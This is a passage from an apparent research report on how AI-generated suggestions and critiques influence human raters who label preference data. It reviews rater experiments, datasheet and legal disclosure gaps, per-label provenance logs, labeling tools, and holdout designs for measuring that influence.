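The same suggestion can also affect two raters differently. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 raters to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. The raters were told that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and planted errors in some. Raters who had expressed favorable views of AI in a survey a week earlier accepted more of the wrong figures, and sceptical raters rejected more of the correct ones. A bonus for the most accurate raters had no clear effect, and neither did making the first three figures all correct or all wrong. The second result is surprising if people learn how far to trust a system from its early performance.

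Raters noticed 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Every rater saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors raters would have made without them. The results suggest that a rater's review of a suggestion is much less reliable on some items than on others.

A complete copy of what a rater read may not show which way it moved the label. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the plausibility of answers to everyday questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Some people also read an argument that GPT-4o had written for or against the answer. Arguments against a correct answer lowered its rating by 1.1 to 1.4 points on average, and arguments for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point. But arguments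 for a correct answer also lowered its rating, by 0.3 points on one set of questions and 0.4 on the other.

Palta and colleagues suggest that readers begin to doubt that a fact is obvious when somebody argues that it is plausible. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters may account for part of the effect. If the finding holds, an auditor who reads a favorable critique in a log cannot assume that the critique made the rater more favorable to the answer.

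A record that the rater checked the model's work is also hard to interpret. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, raters read long answers from GPT-4 and could research them online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including wrong ones, yet a log of the pages they visited would look like independent checking.

### Experiments on preferences

Over-reliance is harder to define for a preference between two answers, because there may be no correct choice. Jain and colleagues remark that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions of human preference. Assistance can still help a rater notice something in an answer that they would have cared about, so influence on a preference is not always a fault. But a researcher cannot distinguish good influence from bad by checking the labels against the facts.

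*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested an interface meant to help raters compare two chatbot answers without recommending either one. GPT-4 splits each answer into short claims, another model fades the claims it scores as less relevant to the question, and lines connect similar claims in the two answers. Each of 160 raters judged five pairs with this interface and five with an ordinary one. Their choices matched the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one. They took 18 seconds longer on average with the new interface.

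The 4.7-point difference is small compared with the effect of suggested tags, but it is only a minimum for the influence, because changes toward the reference labels and changes away from them cancel out. The reference labels are also error-prone choices by other raters, so a closer match is not necessarily a better judgment. The study also used only ten pairs. One rater commented that the ordinary interface "was all my own personal interpretation", which suggests that the help felt like more than a change of layout. Because the fading directs attention, a relevance model that gave too little weight to safety warnings, for example, could steer raters without recommending a response.

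Experiments outside language models show that the information raters see can strongly affect which of two options they prefer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared short journeys by a vehicle in a simple game. The researchers wanted the choices to follow a particular formula, such as the total points earned on each journey. Showing raters the calculated figures or training them to apply the formula brought their choices close to it. Rewording the question had a weaker effect, which was significant only in some settings. However, the figures were correct calculations from the rules of the game, which raters have more reason to accept than a model's assessment of a poem.

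Raters can be inconsistent enough to hide an effect of this size. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is tiny, but if repeat judgments are generally this unstable, about a third of the labels would change in a before-and-after comparison even if the assistance had no effect. A second group that repeats the task without help would show how much of the change is noise.

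Asking raters whether a model's output influenced them is unlikely to show whether it did. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. On a fifth of the pairs, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to report 91% of these swaps, and many justified a choice they had not made. They could no longer see the two answers side by side, which made the swap harder to spot. The result means that a rater's written reasons are poor evidence of how the rater reached the choice, but it does not measure how readily raters accept suggestions, because no assistant model took part.

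None of these four experiments compared raters who saw a model's verdict on a pair of answers with raters who did not. The 41-to-47-point effect on tags is a poor guide to what such a comparison would find, because unassisted raters had applied only 40% of GPT-4's tags, which left a lot of room for the overlap to rise. There is less room when raters choose between two answers. If 65% of them would choose the suggested answer anyway, the suggestion can change the choices of at most the other 35%. However, raters who have no firm preference may be easily swayed. The influence would then fall mainly on close pairs, and an average over a whole dataset would understate the effect on those pairs.

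## What datasheets and public disclosures say about assistance

People who download or buy a preference dataset never see the raters' screens, so they depend on what the makers have written about the dataset as a whole. This is usually a datasheet, in which the makers answer a standard set of questions about how the dataset was made. The best-known question sets cover the raters' backgrounds, pay and instructions. Most don't ask whether raters could see a model's output, so a maker can answer every question truthfully without mentioning assistance.

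### The standard questions

Datasheets come from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet describing its behavior, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for data, with questions ranging from why the makers created a dataset to who maintains it. This is still standard advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organizations require a datasheet before admitting any training dataset to a registry.

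"Datasheets for Datasets" asks a dataset's makers whether the software they used to clean or label the data is available. They could name the assistant model in reply, but they could just as fairly name the website where raters clicked, or answer "no". The paper also asks what procedures they used to collect the data, and lists "manual human curation" and "software program" as separate examples. It also asks whether people reported the data or the makers inferred it, for instance by having a model guess someone's age. A preference that a rater enters after reading a model's verdict is partly reported and partly inferred, though most makers would surely class it as reported.

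A broader question covers anything in the collection or labeling that might affect future uses. A dataset's maker would mention AI suggestions here if they thought the suggestions distorted labels, but probably not if they saw them as a way to save time.

Gebru and colleagues state that they did not intend datasheets to track provenance or to prove what a dataset contains, so it would be unfair to fault datasheets for lacking the history of each label. But readers outside the company that made the data rarely get anything more detailed than a datasheet.

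Two related forms are no better at recording AI assistance. Data Statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018 for language data, concentrate on people, including the native language and social background of those who label. A complete data statement would describe the raters well but omit what they saw on their screens, including any AI suggestions. Data Cards, which researchers at Google developed, began as a lighter version of the datasheet. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, describe them as summaries of the critical details that people need during a project. A Data Card would therefore mention AI suggestions only if the team considered them critical.

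*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), whose 25 questions all concern crowdsourced data, comes closer to covering AI assistance. Dataset makers must supply the precise instructions they gave to raters, so readers will learn of an AI assessment shown next to the answers if the instructions mention it. The instructions may not mention an assessment that simply appears in the interface. Makers must also explain how individual responses relate to the released labels, which would reveal NVIDIA's rule of keeping three scores out of five. The form therefore covers what happens to a label after the rater enters it better than what happens before.

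The same work includes sample answers for an invented project in which raters judge how toxic 20,000 tweets are. The project's fictional creators admit that some raters will click through as fast as they can. They discard answers that took too little time and assume that any remaining careless answers are randomly distributed. With an assistant model in the interface, neither the time filter nor the assumption would be reliable. Schroeder's raters spent longer on each quotation when they had suggestions, so a minimum time would not have caught them. Raters who accept every suggestion without thinking all make the same mistakes, so their errors do not cancel out.

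### Machine-readable forms

Newer dataset documentation is machine-readable. One such format is Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) adds 20 fields on responsible AI, six of which concern labeling. They cover the labeling method, the platform that human raters used, how raw responses became final labels, the number of human labels per item, the raters' demographics, and the annotation software.

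An assistant model fits badly into these fields. The examples given for annotation software are programs that label text on their own, such as those that pick out the names of people and places. Listing an assistant model there suggests that it did the labeling, while leaving it out suggests that people worked alone. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues likewise describe labels as coming from either human input or machine annotation. The field for the number of human labels also doesn't distinguish three raters who read the same suggestion from three independent raters.

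Datasheet answers are free text, so a search engine can find datasets with an entry in the field for annotation software but cannot reliably identify those in which raters saw a model's verdict. The datasheet format from Bridge2AI, a US program for biomedical data, adds a field for the accuracy of annotation tools. Accuracy is useful to know, but it does not measure influence, since raters may ignore a good model or follow a poor one.

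MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) lets dataset makers record the origin of a single value in a dataset. In one of its examples, the maker credits the labels to software, and in another, to individual raters, with their age and gender. No example shows a label credited to both a rater and a model.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, makes the clearest request for the missing information. Its *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for researchers who submit datasets, has a section on who or what carried out each step. If a language model labeled the data and people then reviewed its labels, researchers should "describe that interaction clearly", because both the model and the reviewers affect the quality and bias of the result. Researchers should also name any model that generated data, give its version, and explain how they prompted it.

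A researcher who filled out a datasheet fully would disclose pre-filled verdicts and almost certainly suggestions. They might not mention critiques or evidence selected by a model, since a model that only points out faults has not labeled anything. The datasheet has no specific place to report what share of labels were made with assistance or how the assistance influenced them.

The same form has a yes-or-no field for synthetic content. Models write the answers in most preference datasets, so the correct entry for those datasets is "yes" whether or not the raters used AI.

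### One dataset, two datasheets

Suppose a company publishes 100,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, made by a vendor's 240 raters between March and August 2026, with three raters judging each pair. The questions below are condensed from Gebru and colleagues. The middle column gives the usual answers, and the right column adds what they leave out.

| Question | Usual answer | Fuller answer |
|---|---|---|
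| How did the company acquire the labels? | Raters compared two answers to each prompt. | Raters judged 38,000 pairs without a model's output and 62,000 with it. |
| What procedure did raters follow? | They worked in a web interface. | On 40,000 pairs the interface showed a critique of each answer. On 22,000 it showed a suggested verdict with reasons. |
| What software did the company use for labeling? | Its own platform, which is not public. | The same platform and an assistant model: version 1 until May 31 (25,000 pairs), then version 2 (37,000 pairs). |
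| Who took part, and under what rules? | 240 contractors, whom the vendor paid by the hour. | The same contractors. The vendor forbade outside chatbots and blocked copying from the page, but could not check raters' phones. Nobody knows how many broke the rule. |
| Did the company clean the data? | It removed pairs on which raters disagreed. | It removed 12,000 such pairs: 9,000 unassisted and 3,000 assisted. |
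| Could anything about the labeling affect future uses? | All prompts are in English. | Suggestions also changed labels. The company hid the suggestion on a random 5,000 pairs. Before cleaning, raters chose the model's preferred answer on 68% of those, and on 84% of pairs where they saw the suggestion. |

Every answer in the middle column is true, but someone who read only that column would think three people had judged each pair independently and have no reason to ask whether a model had assisted them.

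The answer on cleaning matters because removing disagreements can change the share of assisted pairs. The company started with 47,000 unassisted pairs and 65,000 assisted ones. Its rule removed 19% of the unassisted pairs but only 5% of the assisted ones, because shared suggestions increase agreement, as the previous section described. This raised the assisted share from 58% to 62%. A buyer who knows only that the company removed disagreements can't tell that the share changed.

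The 5,000 pairs with a hidden suggestion are an unassisted holdout, a randomly chosen share of items that raters judge without assistance. Raters chose the model's preferred answer 16 percentage points more often when they saw the suggestion, so at least 16 of every 100 labels given with a suggestion, plus or minus one or two for sampling error, would have been different without it. The other 33,000 unassisted pairs could not replace the holdout because their prompts may have been easier or harder.

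If a buyer later learns that version 1 of the assistant model preferred long answers, they can see from the fuller datasheet that this could affect up to 25,000 pairs, a quarter of the dataset. They still could not tell which pairs to remove or check without a record for each label.

### How often makers answer

People may leave a question on a form unanswered. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 rating tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. The papers often stated how the researchers had recruited raters, how expert the raters were and how much they had labeled. They often left out pay, training, language skills and how much raters agreed, especially when the purpose was to evaluate a model. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven.

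Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to read the papers. They checked it on 72 tasks that people had coded by hand. It agreed with the final human coding about as well as two people agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 versus 0.59). Agreement was only moderate, so individual entries may be wrong, but the broad pattern is probably sound.

The audit also scored each task by the share of relevant details that the paper reported. Ten details count for every task, including guidelines, recruitment, training, expertise, pay and the removal of labels afterwards, but assistance from a model is not among them. If researchers often omit pay, which reviewers have long asked about, they are unlikely to report assistance unprompted.

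Machine-readable dataset descriptions have spread quickly, but a dataset can have one that records nothing about its raters. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models and data. Hugging Face generates this metadata automatically. According to NeurIPS (2026), hosting sites fill in only the core fields, such as file names and formats, and researchers have to add the responsible-AI fields themselves.

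Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that every dataset submitted to the track must include responsible-AI metadata, and that reviewers will see a flag if it is missing. The flag should lead more researchers to fill in the metadata, but a reviewer would probably not notice if a completed form failed to mention that annotators saw AI suggestions. The rule also covers only submitted datasets, and the largest developers keep most of their preference data private.

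### What model developers disclose

For private data, the public has only the technical reports and system cards that developers release with their models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) uses ten questions to assess these documents for six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen). The documents date from 2022 to August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Chalkidis graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (information complete enough to meet open science standards).

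The early documents were the most informative. In 2022 OpenAI reported that about 40 contractors had ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. It also described how it had screened the contractors, and published their instructions and a screenshot of the rating interface. Anthropic described its raters in the same year and released about 160,000 of their comparisons. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 gave the number of comparisons (about 1.4 million) and the scale that raters used.

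A screenshot of the labeling interface is an unusually good disclosure for detecting assistance. Anyone can see whether a suggestion appears on the screen, even though OpenAI did not publish its screenshot to answer that question. A screenshot is also very easy to publish. However, it would not show a chatbot open in another window, and the interface can change later.

Later documents contain much less. For GPT-4 and its successors, Chalkidis found nothing further on how OpenAI hired or prepared raters. Google's first Gemma report says little about collection except that the team gathered pairs of preferences from human raters. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 say that outside companies manage workers who choose between model outputs, among other tasks. The reports on GPT-5 and Claude 4 don't explain whether or how the developers used human preference data.

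None of the ten questions is about assistance, but one is about the design of the rating process, and a developer answering it could have mentioned that raters saw a model's suggestion or critique. The lack of any mention in recent documents is not evidence either way, because developers who no longer describe the rating process at all would not mention an assistant model even if every rater had one.

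Even when developers describe their data, they may not make clear whether human raters had AI assistance. Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentions "combining human-generated data from our vendors with synthetic data". A label that a vendor's rater entered after reading a model's verdict could fit either category, but most readers would assume it was counted as human-generated.

Chalkidis considers secrecy a possible reason for the decline but puts more weight on other causes. Developers now write mainly about new abilities such as reasoning and tool use, they may have had little new to report about human feedback, and they rely more on feedback from models. That growing reliance gives readers more reason to ask what the remaining human labels consist of.

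Chalkidis also objects that developers' silence hides the work of the people who produce the labels, many of them in poorer countries. Calling an AI-assisted label simply "human" also hides the model's part in it. Developers would address both problems by describing what raters did and what help they had.

NVIDIA and Skywork both state in their open-dataset papers whether raters could use chatbots, which shows that such disclosure is possible and takes only a sentence or two. Neither paper gives the share of labels that a model influenced. Chalkidis notes that nobody outside the large developers knows how closely open datasets resemble those the developers use.

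### What the law requires

Laws on training data could in principle force developers to disclose more. The main laws in Europe, California and China all deal with labeling or its results, but none of the provisions below expressly requires a developer to report that raters saw a model's output.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary sorts data by source, under headings such as public datasets, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. A developer can place a preference dataset under one of these headings without describing how raters worked. The synthetic data heading has the same weakness as the yes-or-no field at NeurIPS, because model-written answers may belong there regardless of who judged them.

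Article 10 of the same act sets more detailed rules on data governance for systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must manage how they collect, label and clean their data, and must state what they assume the data measure and represent. If a developer states that it assumes preference labels represent raters' own judgment, it would arguably have to find out whether raters had help. Annex IV requires technical documentation that includes labeling procedures, and Jain, Akhtar and colleagues cite it as one reason for building their format.

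These duties apply to high-risk systems, and an ordinary chatbot is not usually one. The technical documentation is for the authorities, so the public may never see it. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must describe the types of labels in any labeled data and state whether the developer cleaned or processed the data and whether it used synthetic data. A developer could meet the label requirement by writing "preferences between two answers", without mentioning that an AI model assisted the labelers.

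China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, deal with rating work more directly. Developers must write clear and specific rules for labeling, train the people who do it, and check samples of their work for accuracy. The rules could forbid or permit chatbots, but the measures leave that choice to the developer. Accuracy checks would not necessarily reveal a chatbot's influence, because a rater who copies a correct verdict from one would pass.

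### The case against fuller disclosure

Developers have reasons to disclose little. Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet may expose a company to legal risk, including the accidental release of proprietary information. Rating instructions can reveal what a company wants its next model to do, which competitors would like to know. But the fuller datasheet above contains no instructions, prompts or answers. Publishing the share of assisted labels and the form of assistance is fairly safe because it would help competitors little.

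The assistant model's name and version are more sensitive than other details of the assistance. If raters saw verdicts from another company's model, naming it could reveal that the developer had broken that company's terms of use. This gives the developer a strong reason to withhold the name, and buyers an equally strong reason to ask for it. The developer could give the name to an auditor or regulator in confidence and publish the rest.

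Documentation also takes time, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge, and companies have to change their routines to make room for it. But poor documentation makes work for readers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that extracting and checking the details of rating in 41 papers took about €6,300 of staff time, or roughly €150 per paper. The maker could have supplied the same details for far less money. If a company's own interface displays the assistance, its software already determines which pairs come with a critique and which with a suggestion, so counting them is easy. Measuring the assistance's influence is harder because it requires a holdout.

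Many developers buy labels from vendors, who may regard their tools and methods as trade secrets. A developer may therefore be unable to answer questions about AI assistance even if it wants to. It can require the answers in its contract, but this works better for tools the vendor provides than for a chatbot on a rater's phone. In that case, the vendor can report only its rule and how it enforces it, as in the invented datasheet. Saying that nobody knows is still more useful than omitting the question, because the buyer then knows not to assume that the raters worked alone.

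The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure may put the companies that make it at a disadvantage. A company that reports that 62% of its labels were made with AI assistance will have to compete with one that describes similar data only as "human-annotated". Gebru and colleagues hope that datasheets will let dataset makers stand out as transparent, and some buyers may reward that. But a datasheet doesn't prove that its answers are true, and if buyers can't detect false or incomplete answers, a less careful maker can claim the same credit.

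The wording of datasheet questions can at least make it easier to answer candidly. When Gebru and colleagues tested their draft with product teams, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in a separate section. The researchers moved these questions to the relevant stages of the work and, on lawyers' advice, replaced questions about compliance with factual ones. "What model output could raters see while they judged?" is a factual question, so a dataset's maker can answer it without deciding whether the labels should still be called human.

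## What a log of each label must contain

A datasheet can at best give the number of labels that a faulty assistant model may have affected. Identifying those labels requires an annotation log, a time-stamped record of each step in producing a single label.

### One label's history

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, provides a general model for such histories. It describes a thing's origin in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over time and uses or generates entities. An agent has some responsibility for an activity or its result, and may be a person, an organization or running software.

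Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about cutting a cake recipe from 12 servings to 8. The rater uses NVIDIA's scale, on which negative scores favor the first answer. The rater enters a score in the interface, then sees a critique with a suggested score and can reconsider. The label's history has five activities.

| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
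| Writing the critique | Question, both answers, the assistant's prompt | Critique with a suggestion of −2 | Assistant model, for the developer |
| Judging alone | Question, both answers | First judgment: +1 | Rater, for the vendor |
| Judging again | The same, plus the critique and the first judgment | Final judgment: −1 | Rater, for the vendor |
| Averaging | Final judgments of three raters | Stored label: −1 | Developer's software |
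| Filtering | Stored label, rule on disagreement | Entry in the finished dataset | Developer's software |

The first and final judgments are separate entities, just as W3C treats a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as two entities, so the history keeps both the +1 and the −1. The rating instructions are what W3C calls a plan, a set of steps that an agent intends to follow. A plan is also an entity and can have its own history, which is useful if a model drafted the instructions.

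The log needs timestamps because, under W3C's definition of usage, an entity cannot affect an activity before the activity begins to use it. For example, if a rater entered +1 before the critique appeared, that critique cannot have influenced the +1, although critiques of earlier pairs may have.

Showing that the final −1 derives from the critique is harder. Under the W3C standard, one entity derives from another only if there was some influence, and the standard doesn't specify how to establish influence. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. A rater can likewise read a critique and ignore it. A log should therefore record that the critique was on the rater's screen, which software can observe, without claiming that the label derives from it, which software can't observe.

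The provenance model covers two of the three senses in which people call a label human. It can record who entered the label and that the rater acted on behalf of a vendor that keeps some of the responsibility. It cannot record whose judgment determined the choice, because that depends on influence, which cannot be established from a history of events.

### A sample record

For the recipe label, a full record might look like this.

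| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and answers | Pair 20417; answers 20417-1 and 20417-2 |
| Rater | R-0173 |
| Instructions | Version 4 |
| Assistance assigned | Critique and suggestion, after a first judgment |
| Assistant | Critique model, version 2; prompt version 7 |
| Exact output | "Answer 2 cuts the flour by a third but not the baking powder. Answer 2 is too chatty. Suggested score: −2." |
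| Pair opened | May 20, 2026, 10:00:31 |
| First judgment | +1, at 10:02:14 |
| Output appeared | 10:02:15 |
| Final judgment | −1, at 10:03:02 |
| Edits to pre-filled reasons | Kept the comment on baking powder, deleted the one on tone, added nothing |
| Time spent | 103 seconds up to the first judgment, 47 after the output appeared |
| Aggregation | June 2: averaged with −2 and −1 from two other raters, rounded to −1 |
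| Filtering | June 3: kept, because the three scores lie within two points |
| Reversal | None |

The log must hold the AI's exact output, not just the model's name, because the output may be impossible to recreate later. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose sentences for relabeling, and Anthropic retired that model in February 2026. They also note that the output of some commercial models varies slightly from run to run, even at the setting meant to make it repeatable.

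The prompt version matters because the same model can give different verdicts under different instructions. Megagon Labs' labeling tool MEGAnno+ registers each model "agent" as a combination of the model's name, version and settings with a prompt template, so a change to any of them creates a new agent. A developer could use the same rule to number its assistants.

Later steps should add entries to the log without changing earlier ones. If a reward model reverses a stored label of −1, the log should keep the −1 and add the new value, the date and the reward model's version. Otherwise the reversed label will look as if a rater chose it.

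Some entries are less informative than they seem. "Output appeared" means only that the text was on the screen. The rater may not have read it. The 47 seconds may include a phone call. The record also cannot show whether the rater consulted a chatbot on another device.

### What labeling tools store

The documentation of three labeling tools shows that most of these fields are feasible to record, although none of the three stores them all. The *Create annotation* page for HumanSignal's Label Studio lists the fields of a finished label. Argilla's *rg.Suggestion* covers what a model proposes, and Argilla's *rg.Response* covers what a rater answers. Potato, which Jurgens presents in *Potato 2.0* (2026), keeps the most detailed record, described in Potato's *Behavioral Tracking and Analytics*. A dash in the table means that the documented records have no such field.

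| Field | Label Studio | Argilla | Potato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item and rater | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction version | – | Text for the whole dataset, no version | – |
| Assistant model | Model version | Model name | – |
| Prompt version | – | – | – |
| Output | Prediction | Suggestion and its score | Suggestions shown |
| Time it appeared | – | – | Yes |
| First and final judgment | In the paid edition | Current answer only | Every change |
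| Time spent | Total | – | Total, and time from suggestion to decision |
| Later steps | Reviewers' actions | – | Reviewers' decisions, in a separate file |

In Label Studio, a finished label can point to the prediction it started from. If a project turns on the setting that shows predictions to raters, the tool automatically copies them into each new label, according to HumanSignal, so raters begin with a pre-filled verdict. The original prediction is read-only and stays the same when the rater edits the copy, so the two are easy to compare. However, the rater may not have seen every prediction in the file, because one item can carry predictions from several model versions. The main record also keeps only the last action, such as "submitted" or "fixed and accepted". Label Studio's *List all annotation history items for annotation* describes a history of every step, but the free edition does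 not offer it.

Argilla stores a rater's answer and whether it is a draft, submitted or discarded, but when a rater changes an answer, it has no field for the earlier one. Argilla's *Webhooks internal* explains that the tool can send a time-stamped message to other software whenever a rater creates, changes or deletes a response. A developer can use these messages to keep the earlier answers, but must set up a program to save the messages before rating begins.

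Potato records the old and new value of each change and its source, which can be "user", "keyboard", "prefill" or "ai_accept". The source is the control the rater used, which is a poor guide to whether the judgment was the rater's or the assistant's. A rater who reads a suggestion and then selects the same label by hand may appear under "user" or "keyboard". The documentation's sample analysis counts every suggestion without a recorded acceptance as a rejection, so it might class this rater as independent. The sample record also does not include the assistant model, so a project that switched models halfway would have to separate the labels by date.

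A rater's name on a label does not prove that a person entered it. Label Studio and Argilla both let a script add a label under a user's ID, which is useful for importing old data.

### What edits show

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), OpenAI's paper on CriticGPT, gives an early example of what researchers can learn from a record of edits. Contractors from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT wrote critiques of code that a model had produced. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. In some tasks, the researchers filled in the critique beforehand with CriticGPT's comments, which the contractors could keep, delete, reword or add to.

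The contractors often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. Someone who saw only the finished critiques would think the contractors had written all of the text, when CriticGPT had written much of it.

Deletions are fairly good evidence of human judgment, because a person has to find something wrong with a comment before removing it. They also seem to have been useful, since McAleese and colleagues report that contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer bugs that did not exist.

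An untouched comment is harder to interpret, since the contractor may have checked it for ten minutes or not at all. Contractors also added few comments of their own, perhaps because CriticGPT left little to find, or because a page already full of comments discouraged them from looking further. Contractors who worked without CriticGPT made fewer comments in total, which somewhat supports the first explanation.

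A preference label gives raters much less to edit than a critique does, because they can only change a pre-filled score or leave it. The written reasons that some developers collect with each score are more revealing. In the recipe example, the reason stored under the rater's name is the comment on baking powder, in the model's words.

### Judging before seeing the model's output

A log can hold an independent first judgment only if the interface collects one before showing the model's output. Gao and colleagues at the language-learning company Duolingo knew of Schroeder's experiment on suggested tags. When they relabeled short sentences in 11 languages, they withheld the model's output until the raters had judged for themselves. Raters marked what each sentence implies about its speaker, such as being an adult, a parent or a vegetarian, so these were not preference labels. A senior expert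 then reviewed some of the labels that differed from the model's, and kept the rater's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

Used this way, the model can catch tags that raters miss. In the older labels, which people made as routine work, the tags that raters applied were usually right, but raters often missed about half of the sentences that deserved a given tag. For example, one rater did not apply "vegetarian" to an Italian sentence that means "This doesn't look vegetarian!" Gao and colleagues deliberately picked many sentences on which people and the model disagreed, so raters probably missed a smaller share across the whole collection.

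The order protects only the moment of judgment from model influence. Earlier in the same project, GPT-4o had picked out patterns that experts turned into guidelines, and Claude's disagreements with the old labels had largely determined which sentences the raters saw. A complete log would record both uses.

Gao and colleagues did not measure what the protocol cost. It adds at least a second look. If every pair took the 47 extra seconds of the recipe example, 10,000 pairs would need about 130 more hours of work. A developer could spend the money for those hours on more raters instead. Gao and colleagues could afford only one main rater per language, so they could not calculate how much raters agreed.

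Raters who know that help is coming may also put little effort into the first judgment. A developer can check for this by comparing their first judgments with labels from raters who expect no help. For a contract of several thousand pages, though, an unaided first judgment may be of very little use, and the protocol would add expense to the very tasks for which developers want assistance.

The log records that the recipe rater changed the score from +1 to −1 after the critique appeared. This change doesn't measure the critique's influence, since a second look without the critique might also have changed the score. Because the log keeps the +1, the developer can also add it to the dataset as an unassisted label.

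### Measuring influence with a holdout

Raters who see a suggestion from the start don't record a judgment before seeing it, but the developer can still measure the average influence of suggestions with an unassisted holdout. Suppose an assistant model produces suggestions for 10,000 comparisons, and the software hides them on 1,000 chosen at random. The log has to keep the hidden suggestions as well as the ones raters saw, because the developer needs to know how often raters chose the suggested answer without seeing the suggestion.

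Say that this happened on 55% of the 1,000 pairs, and that raters chose the suggested answer on 70% of the other 9,000. The software picked the pairs at random, so the 55% is also an estimate of what raters would have done on the 9,000 without suggestions. The average influence toward the suggested answer is therefore 15 percentage points. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 9,000) ≈ 0.032

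or 3.2 points. Nearly all of it comes from the smaller group. With only 100 hidden suggestions it would be about 10 points, and with 5,000 it would be 1.9, so beyond a certain size a larger holdout adds little precision. The formula treats the labels as independent, and the true margin is wider if a handful of raters made them all.

Different numbers of changed labels can produce the same 15-point average. Each of the 9,000 labels belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the rater chose the suggested answer and whether the same rater would have chosen it without the suggestion. In every 100 labels, the two groups where the rater chose the suggested answer must add up to 70, and the two where the rater would have chosen it without the suggestion must add up to 55. Many combinations satisfy both conditions, and the table shows the extremes.

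| Labels in every 100 | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the suggested answer and would have anyway | 55 | 25 |
| Chose the suggested answer, would have chosen the other | 15 | 45 |
| Chose the other answer, would have chosen the suggested one | 0 | 30 |
| Chose the other answer and would have anyway | 30 | 0 |

At least 15 of the 70 labels that match a suggestion (21%) would have been different without it, if suggestions never drive raters away from the suggested answer. At most 45 of the 70 (64%) would have been different, if every rater who would have chosen the other answer switches to the suggested one. So out of 6,300 labels that match a suggestion the rater saw, between 1,350 and 4,050 would have been different without it, before allowing for sampling error.

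The true share is probably much closer to the lower figure, because the upper one requires that all 30 raters who went against the suggestion did so only because they had seen it. But some raters may react this way, since people in Palta's experiment rated correct answers as less plausible after reading arguments for them. If suggestions drove away 5 raters in every 100, they must have attracted 20, and the share would be 29%. Raters' ordinary inconsistency can increase the number of labels that would have been different, though it would not produce a 15-point gap by itself.

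The log cannot show which labels the AI's suggestion changed, because a rater who already preferred the suggested answer and one who switched to it can leave identical records. Recording mouse movements or keystrokes would not solve this, because they do not show what each rater would have chosen without the suggestion.

The log can narrow the range for groups of labels. Suppose half of the pairs are close and half are clear, by a measure the developer fixed before rating began.

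| Pairs | Chose the suggested answer when hidden | When shown | Share of matching labels that would have been different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 65% | 70% | 7–50% |
| Close | 45% | 70% | 36–79% |

An engineer correcting a reward model now knows to trust labels on close pairs less. The groups must be based on something that exists whether the suggestion was hidden or shown, such as the topic, the rater or the assistant model's confidence. They can't be based on the time between seeing a suggestion and deciding, because raters don't see suggestions in the holdout. Small groups also give imprecise estimates. Ten equal groups would contain only 100 hidden suggestions each, so each group's estimate would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

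A holdout also has drawbacks. Raters must judge 1,000 pairs without help, and those labels will be worse if the help improves labeling. The holdout also covers only raters who see suggestions on nine pairs out of ten, so the 55% might have been lower or higher among people who had never worked with the assistant model.

### Surveillance and privacy

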